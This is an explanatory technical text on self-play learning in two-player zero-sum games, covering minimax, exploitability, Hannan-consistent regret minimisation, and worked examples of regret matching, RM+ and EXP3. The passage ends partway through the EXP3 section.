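# Hannan-consistent learning in self-play and approximate Nash equilibrium in sequential games

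## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and what self-play should find

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Good play in these games is usually defined by the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can do better by switching alone. Programs often look for an equilibrium through self-play, in which they play against themselves many times and adjust after each result. If both learners are Hannan consistent, meaning that each does about as well in the long run as the best fixed action would have done, their averaged strategies approach an equilibrium. This holds without further conditions when each player makes a single decision per game, but games with several stages require additional conditions.

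### One decision each

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at once. Player 1 receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Player 2 receives 1 minus that amount.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0 | 1 |

This table defines a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row while player 2 picks a column, and the entry is player 1's payoff. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 rather than 0, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's preferences. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) uses the same convention, with all payoffs between 0 and 1.

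A player who always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The protection is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If player 1 uses the distribution x over rows, player 2 uses y over columns, and M(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, player 1's expected payoff is

u(x, y) = Σ x(i) M(i, j) y(j), summed over all i and j.

In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's expected payoff is then u = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p = 1/2, this equals 1/2 whatever q is, so player 1 can guarantee 1/2. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to 1/2 by choosing q = 1/2.

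The mathematician John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the two amounts agree in every finite game of this kind. This is the minimax theorem:

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y).

The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest amount to which player 2 can limit player 1. This common amount is the value of the game, written v. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains the theorem through the order of play: a player who must announce a mixed strategy before the opponent chooses loses nothing by going first. If player 1 had to announce a single action in matching pennies, however, player 2 could win every time.

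A best response is a strategy that gives its user the highest payoff against a fixed opposing strategy. At least one best response is always a single action, since a mixture's payoff cannot exceed that of the best action in it. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other. Roughgarden shows that in a zero-sum game the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which player 1's strategy attains the maximum on the left of the theorem and player 2's attains the minimum on the right. Every equilibrium therefore has payoff v, and player 1's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with player 2's strategy from any other, so neither player has to guess which equilibrium the other has chosen. Games of shared interest lack this property. Two people trying to meet in Manhattan have an equilibrium at every intersection, and they miss each other if they pick different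 ones.

### Distance from equilibrium

Learning usually ends near an equilibrium and not on it, so the theory needs a measure of nearness. For a pair (x, y), the amounts that the players could gain by deviating alone are

- for player 1, max_x′ u(x′, y) − u(x, y);
- for player 2, u(x, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′).

The pair is an ε-equilibrium if neither gain exceeds ε. Its exploitability is the sum of the two gains. The term u(x, y) cancels in the sum, which leaves

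exploitability = max_x′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′) = [max_x′ u(x′, y) − v] + [v − min_y′ u(x, y′)].

The first bracket is the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value against y, and the second is the corresponding amount against x. Neither bracket can be negative, and both are zero exactly at equilibrium. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) contains the same rewriting.

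A strategy profile with exploitability at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, because two non-negative gains that sum to at most ε are each at most ε. Conversely, an ε-equilibrium has exploitability at most 2ε, because each of the two gains is at most ε.

Suppose both matching-pennies players show heads with probability 0.6. Player 1 then earns 0.52 on average. Player 1 could earn 0.6 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.08. Player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.4 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.12. The pair is therefore a 0.12-equilibrium with exploitability 0.2. If player 2 instead shows heads with probability 2/3 while player 1 stays at 0.6, both gains become 2/15. The exploitability is then 4/15, twice each player's gain, so the factor of 2 can be reached.

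Papers define "exploitability" in two ways. In *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), it is the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response, and the definition of an ε-equilibrium also requires this sum to be at most ε. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the halved version. Two papers can thus report exploitability scores for the same pair of strategies that differ by a factor of 2.

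### Several stages

In a simultaneous-move game, both players choose at once, see both choices, and move to a new state where they choose again, until the game ends. Every state is a matrix game whose entries are either final payoffs or further games of the same kind, which is why Kovařík and Lisý mention the alternative name "stacked matrix games". The depth D is the largest number of successive decision stages. A strategy is one distribution over actions for each decision point. The definitions of ε-equilibrium and exploitability still apply, with u as the expected payoff at the end of play.

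Here is a game of depth 2. At the first state, the root, player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | go on to matching pennies | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 |

Backward induction solves it from the end. The last stage is matching pennies, which has value 1/2, so we can put 1/2 in the upper left cell and treat the root as an ordinary matrix game. If player 1 plays Up with probability p, the payoff is p/2 against Left and 1 − p against Right. Both equal 1/3 at p = 2/3, and any other p lowers one of them. By the same calculation, player 2 plays Left with probability 2/3. The value of the whole game is 1/3, and in equilibrium the players mix evenly in the pennies stage if they reach it.

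The part of a game that starts from one state is a subgame. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it is also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players' own strategies never lead to. If we add a third row, Out, that ends the game and pays player 1 the full 1 whatever player 2 does, player 1 will play Out every time. Player 2 could then plan to show heads every time in the pennies stage, and the pair of strategies would still be a Nash equilibrium because player 1 has nothing left to gain. Subgame perfection rules out this plan because, if player 1 plays Up by mistake and player 2 has played Left, it lets player 1 win 1, whereas mixing heads and tails equally would have limited player 1 to 1/2 on average. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2016) note the practical benefit in *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games*, which is that a subgame-perfect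 strategy never lets an opponent win back what they lost through a mistake.

### Hidden moves

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so a player often does not know the exact state of the game. Game theorists call a group of states that the player to move cannot tell apart an information set, and the player must use the same distribution over actions in all of them. Vohra (2015) credits the idea to the mathematician Harold Kuhn. Kuhn also showed that choosing one distribution per information set is as good as choosing randomly among complete plans, if players remember everything they have known and done.

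Simultaneous moves fit into this scheme. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies chooses first and lays the coin face down, and then player 2 chooses. Player 2 could be moving in either of two states, one after heads and one after tails, but because the coin is covered, they form a single information set. Player 2 knows no more than if both had moved at once, so the game is the same as the simultaneous one. Bošanský and colleagues note that this conversion works at every state of a simultaneous-move game, so methods built for hidden information apply to these games too.

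The coin must stay covered, because if it lay face up, player 2 would mismatch it every time and the value would fall from 1/2 to 0. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, make this objection to treating simultaneous decisions as turn-taking, because the player who moves last can then react to the other's move, which the real situation may not allow.

### Why learn an equilibrium at all

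A small matrix game can be solved without learning, because player 1's best guaranteed payoff can be found with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The problem is to choose x and v so that v is as large as possible and x earns at least v against every column. Roughgarden uses this to show that a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a power of the size of the matrix.

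Writing a sequential game as a single matrix can make it too large to solve. With two actions per player and three stages, a full tree has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 states. A complete plan names one action at each state, so each player has 2²¹ plans, about two million, and the matrix needs that many rows and columns. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that an exponentially large linear program takes too long even to write down. Backward induction avoids the matrix by solving 21 small games instead. For games with hidden information, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, describe a linear program by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel that avoids listing the plans, although its strategies may be poor in situations that should never arise. Such methods still have to deal with the tree itself, which has about 370 billion states at twenty stages.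 Pruning can skip some of them, but often not enough.

Bošanský and colleagues compared exact and sampling methods on a suite of simultaneous-move games. With plenty of time, the exact methods were clearly better, and their best pruning technique solved some games in under 2% of the time that plain backward induction took. When a program had only seconds to choose a move, the exact methods were less competitive and sampling could find good strategies. The case for learning is therefore strongest when the game is too large to enumerate or time is short. Roughgarden gives another argument for learning that also applies to small games. Solving a linear program does not resemble how players make decisions, whereas a simple rule that each player can follow using their own payoffs and past play would explain how they might reach an equilibrium.

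Self-play, in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), is the usual setting for such rules. It produces very strong players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Ataraxos, introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), defeated the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which the identities of most opposing pieces are hidden. Such results measure strength against particular opponents and do not bound exploitability, which depends on the worst possible opponent.

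Self-play does not automatically reach an equilibrium. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information but can oscillate when information is hidden. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same failure as a cycle in which agents may forget how to play against their own earlier versions. Even matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ, can produce such a cycle. If both players start with heads and then best-respond to each other's previous coin, play moves from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads) and back to (heads, heads). No single round is an equilibrium, but each player shows heads exactly half the time over the cycle, and this pair of average strategies is an equilibrium.

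### The guarantee and its premises

Self-play is trustworthy because of a result about the players' average strategies, which Becker and Sunberg state for matrix games. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Regret is how much better the best fixed action would have done than the player did. The average strategy is the mean of the strategies used over all rounds.

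The claim that Hannan-consistent self-play finds an approximate Nash equilibrium requires two players with opposed payoffs, since the minimax theorem applies to such games. Both players must also have small regret. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads, the matching player can have no regret by always showing heads too, but that strategy is as exploitable as any in the game. The output must be each player's average strategy, because the final strategy may be only one point in a cycle.

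The regret must also be measured with the right payoffs. In a matrix game these are the entries of the matrix. In a game with stages, the right payoff for a choice at the root includes the value of whatever follows, but the learners see only the results of later play, which is still changing. Suppose that, in the two-stage game above, the learners at the root come to value the pennies stage at 0.8 when it is worth 0.5. With no regret on those payoffs, player 1 would settle on Up with probability 5/9 instead of 2/3. An opponent who always plays Left and then mixes evenly would hold player 1 to 5/18, about 0.28, although player 1 could have guaranteed 1/3.

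## Hannan consistency: doing as well as the best fixed action

The guarantee for self-play assumes that both learners have small regret. To define regret, suppose a player chooses among K actions in each of T rounds, and let x_i(t) be the payoff, between 0 and 1, that action i would bring in round t. If the player takes action i(t), their external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max_i Σ x_i(t) − Σ x_i(t)(t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

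where the last term adds up the payoffs of the actions actually taken. The average regret is r(T) = R(T)/T. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads in 7 rounds out of 10 and the matching player wins 5 of the 10. Always showing heads would have won 7, so the regret is 2 and the average regret is 0.2. Regret can also be negative, because a player who switches at the right moments can beat every fixed action.

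Kovařík and Lisý call a rule ε-Hannan consistent if

lim sup r(T) ≤ ε as T → ∞, with probability 1,

and Hannan consistent if this holds for ε = 0. The upper limit (lim sup) is there because average regret may keep fluctuating and never settle. The condition means that, for any margin δ > 0, the average regret eventually drops below ε + δ and stays there.

The probability refers to the random choices that the rule makes. Average regret may stay too high in some runs, but those runs must have total probability zero. This is stricter than requiring small expected regret. A rule that ended with average regret 0.1 half the time and −0.1 otherwise would have zero expected regret but would not be Hannan consistent.

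The condition must also hold for every strategy of the opponent, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) states in its definition. The opponent may know the player's rule and react to everything that has happened so far, but must move without seeing the player's current random choice.

The best fixed action is a modest standard. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, explain why no rule can meet a much higher one. A player who foresaw every coin in matching pennies would win every round, but no rule can guarantee winning more than half. They also point out that if the opponent alternates heads and tails, a Hannan-consistent player need only win half the rounds, although the pattern is obvious. Their stronger criterion sorts the rounds into categories, such as those that follow heads and those that follow tails, and compares the player with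 the best action in each category.

### Why the rule must randomise

No deterministic rule is Hannan consistent in matching pennies. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the matching player's next coin and show the other side, so the player earns 0 in all T rounds. The opponent shows one side at least T/2 times, so always showing that side would have won at least T/2 rounds against the same coins. The average regret is therefore at least 1/2 for every T. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the proof for any number of actions, and *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits the result to Cover.

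Fictitious play is a natural rule that fails in this way. The player counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to their frequencies. If the matching player breaks ties in favour of heads and the opponent alternates, starting with tails, the matching player loses every round, whereas always playing heads or always playing tails would win about half of them.

| Round | Opponent's past coins | Player shows | Opponent shows | Payoff |
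|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | heads | tails | 0 |
| 2 | 1 tails | tails | heads | 0 |
| 3 | 1 heads, 1 tails | heads | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 heads, 2 tails | tails | heads | 0 |

The player never wins, while either fixed action would win half the rounds. Fictitious play still works in self-play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players of a zero-sum game use it, their average payoff converges to the value of the game, a result that comes up in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010). Hannan consistency is thus more than self-play strictly needs, because its guarantee holds whatever rule the opponent uses.

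UCB (upper confidence bound) is another deterministic rule that fails. It is meant for stochastic bandits, problems in which each action's payoffs come from a fixed probability distribution and the player sees only the payoff of the action taken. UCB computes each action's average payoff so far, adds a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often, and takes the action with the highest total. Against the alternating opponent in the table, both averages stay at 0 and only the bonus affects the choice, so UCB also alternates and loses every round. Kovařík and Lisý cite a 2009 result by Shafiei and colleagues that UCB in self-play does not converge to an equilibrium even in a one-stage game.

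Randomising is necessary for Hannan consistency but not sufficient. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round is playing the equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can exploit it. But if the opponent always shows heads, the coin-tosser wins only about half the rounds, when always showing heads would have won them all. A Hannan-consistent rule has to be unpredictable and also exploit predictable opponents.

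### What Hannan and Blackwell proved

The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957, in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*, that such rules exist. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi describe his strategies as a smoothed version of fictitious play, which plays the best response to the opponent's past moves. Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences* gives a rate of order 1/√T for average regret in finite games, uniformly over everything the opponent might play. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and the name "Hannan consistency" may date only from a 2001 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell.

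Hartline's review explains why smoothing helps, using a later rule called Perturbed Follow the Leader. Before choosing, the player gives each action a random head start by tossing a coin that has a small probability q of landing heads. The player tosses until the coin lands heads and credits the action with one imaginary unit of payoff for each tails. The player then takes the action with the highest total payoff, including the head start.

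1. Imagine a player who could see each round's payoffs before choosing and always took the action that would lead after the round. This player does at least as well as the best fixed action, because the leading total can never rise by more than the new leader earns in that round.
2. The real player has to choose before seeing the payoffs. The head starts usually leave a clear gap between the leader and the rest, so with probability at least 1 − q the leader is the same before and after the round. The real player therefore earns at least 1 − q times as much as the imaginary one.
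3. The head starts can mislead the player, but this costs no more than the largest of them, which is at most (1 + ln K)/q on average.

A small q makes the choice stable but also makes the head starts large. Setting q = √((1 + ln K)/T) balances these effects and gives expected regret of at most 2√(T(1 + ln K)). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 260, or 0.026 per round. If the opponent can react, the player should draw new head starts every round, because otherwise the opponent could infer them from past play.

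Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, provided tools for achieving Hannan consistency geometrically. In his setting, the payoff in each round is a vector instead of a number, and a set of vectors is approachable if the player can make the average payoff vector converge to it whatever the opponent does. A convex set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy y of the opponent, the player has a mixed strategy x whose expected payoff vector against y lies in the set.

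To apply this to regret, let coordinate i of the vector be the payoff action i would have brought minus the payoff the player received. In matching pennies, if the player who wins by matching shows heads against tails, the vector is (0, 1), because heads would have done no better and tails would have earned 1 more. The average of each coordinate is the average regret for not having played that action, so Hannan consistency means approaching the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. This set passes the test because a player who knew y could play a best response to it, which would leave no action with positive expected regret.

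The theorem holds even though the player does not know y. After each round, the player finds the point of the target set nearest to the total regret vector. There is always a mixed strategy that, in expectation, pushes the total no further in the direction away from that point, whatever the opponent plays. Perchet shows that the expected squared distance from the set then grows by at most a constant κ per round. After T rounds, the total is typically within √(κT) of the set, and the average within √(κ/T). Regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, is a strategy of this kind.

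Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that he had not seen that approachability applied to his problem. He recalled that Blackwell later recognised the connection and published it.

### The √T lower bound

No rule can keep its worst-case regret below the order of √T. If the opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin every round, the player can expect to win T/2 rounds whatever they do. But the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, so the best fixed action in hindsight, which is to play the side that came up more often, usually wins more than T/2.

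The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails follows a random walk, and after T rounds its expected distance from zero is about √(2T/π). The more frequent side's advantage over T/2 is half that distance, so the player's expected regret is about √(T/(2π)), or 0.4√T. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) credits Cover with showing that this is the best achievable worst-case regret for two actions as T grows. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) proves a lower bound for finite T that is less than 0.6 below √(T/(2π)).

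The regret is about 4 after 100 rounds and about 40 after 10,000, or 0.04 and 0.004 per round. Average regret still goes to zero, as Hannan consistency requires, but cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

With more actions, the opponent can toss a separate coin for each one's payoff. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that expected regret then approaches √((T/2) ln K) when T and K are both large. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) gives a version for finite T and K, and notes that the regret of known algorithms never exceeds √((T/2) ln K). Both results assume full feedback, where the player sees what every action would have paid. Under bandit feedback, where the player sees only the payoff of the action taken, the lower bound is of order √(KT). Gerchinovitz (2016) attributes this bound to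 Auer and colleagues in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*. These bounds all concern the worst opponent, and a learner in self-play may face an easier one.

### Swap regret

External regret compares the player's payoff with the payoff from using a single action throughout. Swap regret lets the player choose a separate replacement for each action and apply it every time that action was used. With two actions, a player without external regret has no swap regret either, so an example of swap regret without external regret needs at least three actions. Suppose two people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

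| Rounds | Player | Opponent | Player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | rock | paper | 0 |
| 10 | paper | rock | 10 |
| 10 | scissors | scissors | 5 |

The player earns 15 points. The opponent used each action ten times, so any fixed action would also have earned 15, and the external regret is zero. But replacing every rock with scissors would have added 10 points, and replacing every scissors with rock would have added another 5, so the swap regret is 15, or half a point per round.

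Small swap regret implies small external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is a permitted swap. The converse is false, and Perchet notes that some Hannan-consistent rules have swap regret that grows in proportion to T. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that converts any rule without external regret into one without swap regret. Small swap regret matters mainly when the players' interests are not opposed, where it leads to correlated equilibrium, while small external regret is enough in two-player zero-sum games.

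### Opponents who react

The main objection to external regret is that it holds the opponent's past moves fixed, although the opponent might have acted differently if the player had. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The opponent uses Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. A player who always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each round after that. Given the opponent's actual moves, defecting was the best choice in every round, so the player has no external regret, even though always cooperating would have earned 0.6 per round.

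Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a remedy. It compares the player's total reward with what they would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted. In the example above, it approaches 0.4 per round. No rule can keep policy regret small against every opponent, since an opponent might punish a wrong first move forever. All actions then give the same reward, so external regret is zero while policy regret grows with every round. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of moves, the player can make policy regret grow more slowly than T by repeating each action for a block of rounds and learning from the block's average reward.

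Policy regret can conflict with external regret, so it is not simply a stricter version of it. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. A player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for changing it, but a player whose last two actions differed earns 0. Always repeating one action earns 1/2 per round, the most that any player can sustain. It also has external regret of about 1/2 per round, because changing action would have earned 1 in each round. In this environment, a player can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

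Perchet reviews several defenses of external regret. One assumes that the opponent does not react, which he finds unsatisfactory. He thinks it somewhat better to argue that a player who knows nothing about the opponent cannot infer what they would have done, and so can use only the actual moves. He himself suggests treating regret as a measure of how well the player predicted the opponent, not as a way of ranking strategies. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the meaning of regret "ambiguous" against a reacting opponent, and gives its connection with equilibria in games as the main reason to study it there.

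That connection makes the objection harmless in a repeated matrix game. The matrix entries do not depend on earlier rounds, so a fixed action's average payoff against the opponent's past moves equals its expected payoff against a mixed strategy with the same frequencies. The test for a Nash equilibrium also holds the other player's strategy fixed, so how the opponent would have reacted during learning does not affect whether the average strategies are close to equilibrium.

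If the game is zero-sum and both players are Hannan consistent, player 1 would not have gained in the long run by using one action throughout, even with player 2's rule reacting to it. Against that action, player 2 has a fixed reply that holds player 1 to the value v or less, and player 2's rule does at least as well as that reply in the long run. By the same reasoning, player 1's actual rule earns at least v per round in the long run. For two-player games in general, Arora, Dinitz and their co-authors prove a related result for rules whose strategies change little when the opponent's last few moves are altered. If both players use such rules and have small external regret, their policy regret, measured over a limited number of recent moves, is small too.

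Both arguments rely on the payoffs staying fixed. In a game with several stages, the payoffs change with play at later stages, which depends on how often earlier choices at the root led to those stages.

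## Regret matching and EXP3, step by step

Kovařík and Lisý study two Hannan-consistent rules, regret matching and EXP3, in self-play. Regret matching in its basic form needs full feedback, while EXP3 works with bandit feedback.

### The regret matching update

As before, let x_i(t) be the payoff that action i would bring in round t, and let p_i(t) be the probability with which the player chooses it. The player's expected payoff is the average of the x_i(t) under these probabilities. The regret for action i in that round is

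d_i(t) = x_i(t) − Σ_j p_j(t) x_j(t),

and R_i(t) is the sum of these regrets over rounds 1 to t. Write [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0. The player's next strategy is

p_i(t+1) = [R_i(t)]₊ / Σ_j [R_j(t)]₊.

If no action has positive regret, the denominator is zero and the player mixes uniformly.

The name regret matching comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), but the paper's main procedure is a different rule. It tracks a separate regret for each pair of actions, which is the gain from having replaced one with the other, and the player tends to repeat the last action. The rule above appears later in the paper as a particularly simple way to be Hannan consistent against any opponent, and Becker and Sunberg call this later rule regret matching.

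Regret matching gives probability to every action that would have earned more than the player actually did, in proportion to the difference, and none to the others. Fictitious play chooses only the best reply to past play. Regret matching has no parameter to set, and doubling all payoffs doubles all regrets, so the probabilities don't change.

### Three rounds by hand

In this example, both players use regret matching and start from uniform play in the matrix game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1/2). Player 2 receives 1 minus the entry. The game is the root of the earlier two-stage game, with the pennies stage replaced by its value of 1/2 and both players' actions listed in reverse order. Its value is 1/3, and in equilibrium each player chooses the first action with probability 1/3.

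| Round | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy | Player 1's regrets | Player 1's totals | Player 2's regrets | Player 2's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/8, −1/8) | (1/8, −1/8) | (−1/8, 1/8) | (−1/8, 1/8) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (1/8, 3/8) | (−1, 0) | (−9/8, 1/8) |
| 3 | (1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1) | (−3/8, 1/8) | (−1/4, 1/2) | (1/8, 0) | (−1, 1/8) |

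In round 1, the top row would earn player 1 an expected 1/2 and the bottom row 1/4, while the even mixture earns 3/8. Only the top row has positive regret, so player 1 chooses it with certainty in round 2. Player 2 moves to the right column for the same reason, so player 1 earns 0, while the bottom row would have earned 1/2. Player 1's total regrets are now 1/8 for the top row and 3/8 for the bottom. Choosing rows in proportion to these gives the strategy (1/4, 3/4) for round 3.

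After three rounds, the largest total regrets are 1/2 for player 1 and 1/8 for player 2, so the largest average regrets are 1/6 and 1/24. The average strategies are (7/12, 5/12) and (1/6, 5/6). The bottom row earns 5/12 against player 2's average strategy, and the right column holds player 1's average strategy to 5/24. The exploitability of the pair is therefore 5/12 − 5/24 = 5/24, which equals the sum of the two average regrets.

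### Why the average regret is at most √K/√T

Becker and Sunberg outline a short proof that tracks the sum of the squared positive regrets, Φ(t) = Σ_i ([R_i(t)]₊)².

1. A round's regrets average to zero under the player's own strategy, because Σ p_i(t) d_i(t) is the expected payoff minus itself. The probabilities are proportional to the positive parts of the earlier totals, so Σ [R_i(t−1)]₊ d_i(t) = 0 as well. In round 3 of the example, player 1's sum is 1/8 × (−3/8) + 3/8 × 1/8 = 0. If no total is positive, every term is zero.
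2. For any total R and new regret d, ([R + d]₊)² is at most ([R]₊ + d)². Expanding the square and summing over actions gives Φ(t) ≤ Φ(t−1) + 2 Σ [R_i(t−1)]₊ d_i(t) + Σ d_i(t)². The middle sum is zero by step 1. Each d_i(t) lies between −1 and 1, so the last sum is at most K.
3. Φ starts at 0 and rises by at most K per round, which gives Φ(T) ≤ KT. The square of the largest positive regret is one of the terms in Φ, so that regret is at most √(KT). Dividing by T gives √K/√T.

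This is the earlier approachability argument with κ = K, since each round's regret vector is orthogonal to the vector of positive regrets so far. The argument does not depend on the opponent's moves, so the bound holds against every opponent.

The proof compares each action's payoff with the player's expected payoff, while the definition of Hannan consistency uses the payoffs of the actions the player draws. The difference between drawn and expected payoffs has mean zero in every round and never exceeds 1, so its average tends to zero with probability 1 by the law of large numbers. Hart and Mas-Colell instead compute the regrets from drawn actions. The middle sum in step 2 is then zero only on average over the draw, and they use Blackwell's approachability theorem to prove the result with probability 1.

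### Clipping the totals: RM+

Large negative totals can make regret matching slow to respond. In the example, player 2's total for the left column falls by 1 in round 2. From round 4, player 1 chooses the bottom row with certainty, and the left column would earn player 2 an extra 1/2 per round against it. But player 2 stays with the right column through round 6, because the left column's total must first rise from −1 to above zero.

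RM+ removes this delay by resetting negative totals to zero after every round:

Q_i(t) = [Q_i(t−1) + d_i(t)]₊,

with probabilities proportional to Q_i(t). If both players use it in the example, player 1's strategy in round 3 is (1/5, 4/5) instead of (1/4, 3/4), and player 2 returns to the left column in round 4 with probability 8/13.

Resetting can only raise a total, so Q_i(t) is never below R_i(t). By the three steps above, the sum of the squared Q_i(t) also grows by at most K per round, so the worst-case guarantee is √K/√T, the same as for regret matching.

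In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) credit RM+ to Tammelin (2014) and describe regret matching and its variants as the basis of many of the most effective practical methods for computing equilibria. They see the lack of a learning rate to tune as a central advantage, since a program may run thousands of learners at decision points whose payoffs differ in scale. Predictive variants add a forecast of the next round's regrets before choosing a strategy.

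### Estimating the payoffs that the player does not see

Under bandit feedback, the player cannot compute d_i(t), because the payoffs of the other actions stay hidden. Importance weighting replaces each payoff with an estimate:

x̂_i(t) = x_i(t)/p_i(t) if the player draws action i, and 0 otherwise.

Given everything that happened before round t, the expected value of this estimate is

p_i(t) · x_i(t)/p_i(t) + (1 − p_i(t)) · 0 = x_i(t).

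The estimate is therefore unbiased. If an action's payoff is 0.6 and the player chooses it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The estimate remains unbiased against an opponent who reacts to past rounds, as long as the opponent moves without seeing the player's current action.

However, the estimate is noisy. In this example its standard deviation is 1.8, three times the payoff, and at a probability of 0.001 it would be about 19. If the probability were zero, the estimate would always be 0 and therefore biased. Regret matching often assigns probability zero to an action, so the player also has to explore. With probability γ the player draws an action uniformly, and otherwise follows the rule. Every action then has probability at least γ/K, and no estimate exceeds K/γ.

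*A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2001) adapts regret matching to players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received. Kovařík and Lisý use a version for external regret. After receiving payoff x, the player adds x̂_i(t) − x to each action's total, so the drawn action's total rises by x/p_i(t) − x and every other total falls by x. On average, these changes equal the true regrets d_i(t), measured against the strategy that includes exploration.

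The noise weakens the square-root argument. Under full feedback, the squared changes in one round sum to at most K, but with the noise their expected sum can be close to K²/γ. With ten actions and γ = 0.01, that is about 10,000 instead of 10. Kovařík and Lisý report that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi proved that regret matching eventually reaches zero average regret in the bandit setting, but gave an exact bound for finite T only under full feedback.

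### EXP3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) designed EXP3 for bandit feedback from the outset in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Each action has a weight w_i, which starts at 1. In every round the player does the following.

1. Compute the probabilities p_i(t) = (1 − γ) w_i(t)/W(t) + γ/K, where W(t) is the sum of all weights.
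2. Draw an action from these probabilities, receive its payoff and form the estimate x̂_i(t).
3. Multiply the drawn action's weight by exp(γ x̂_i(t)/K) and leave the other weights unchanged.

An action's weight is thus the exponential of γ/K times its estimated total payoff. Suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.2, and the player draws heads in round 1 and wins 1. The estimate is 1/0.5 = 2, the weight of heads becomes e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and the probability of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.54. If the player draws tails in round 2 and wins 1, the estimate is 1/0.46 ≈ 2.17 and the weight of tails becomes about 1.24. Tails has a slightly larger weight, although both actions have won once, because the player was less likely to draw it.

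The theorem of Auer and colleagues is that for any fixed γ,

expected regret ≤ (e − 1) γ G + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the total payoff of the best fixed action and is at most T. The proof estimates the growth of the total weight W in two ways.

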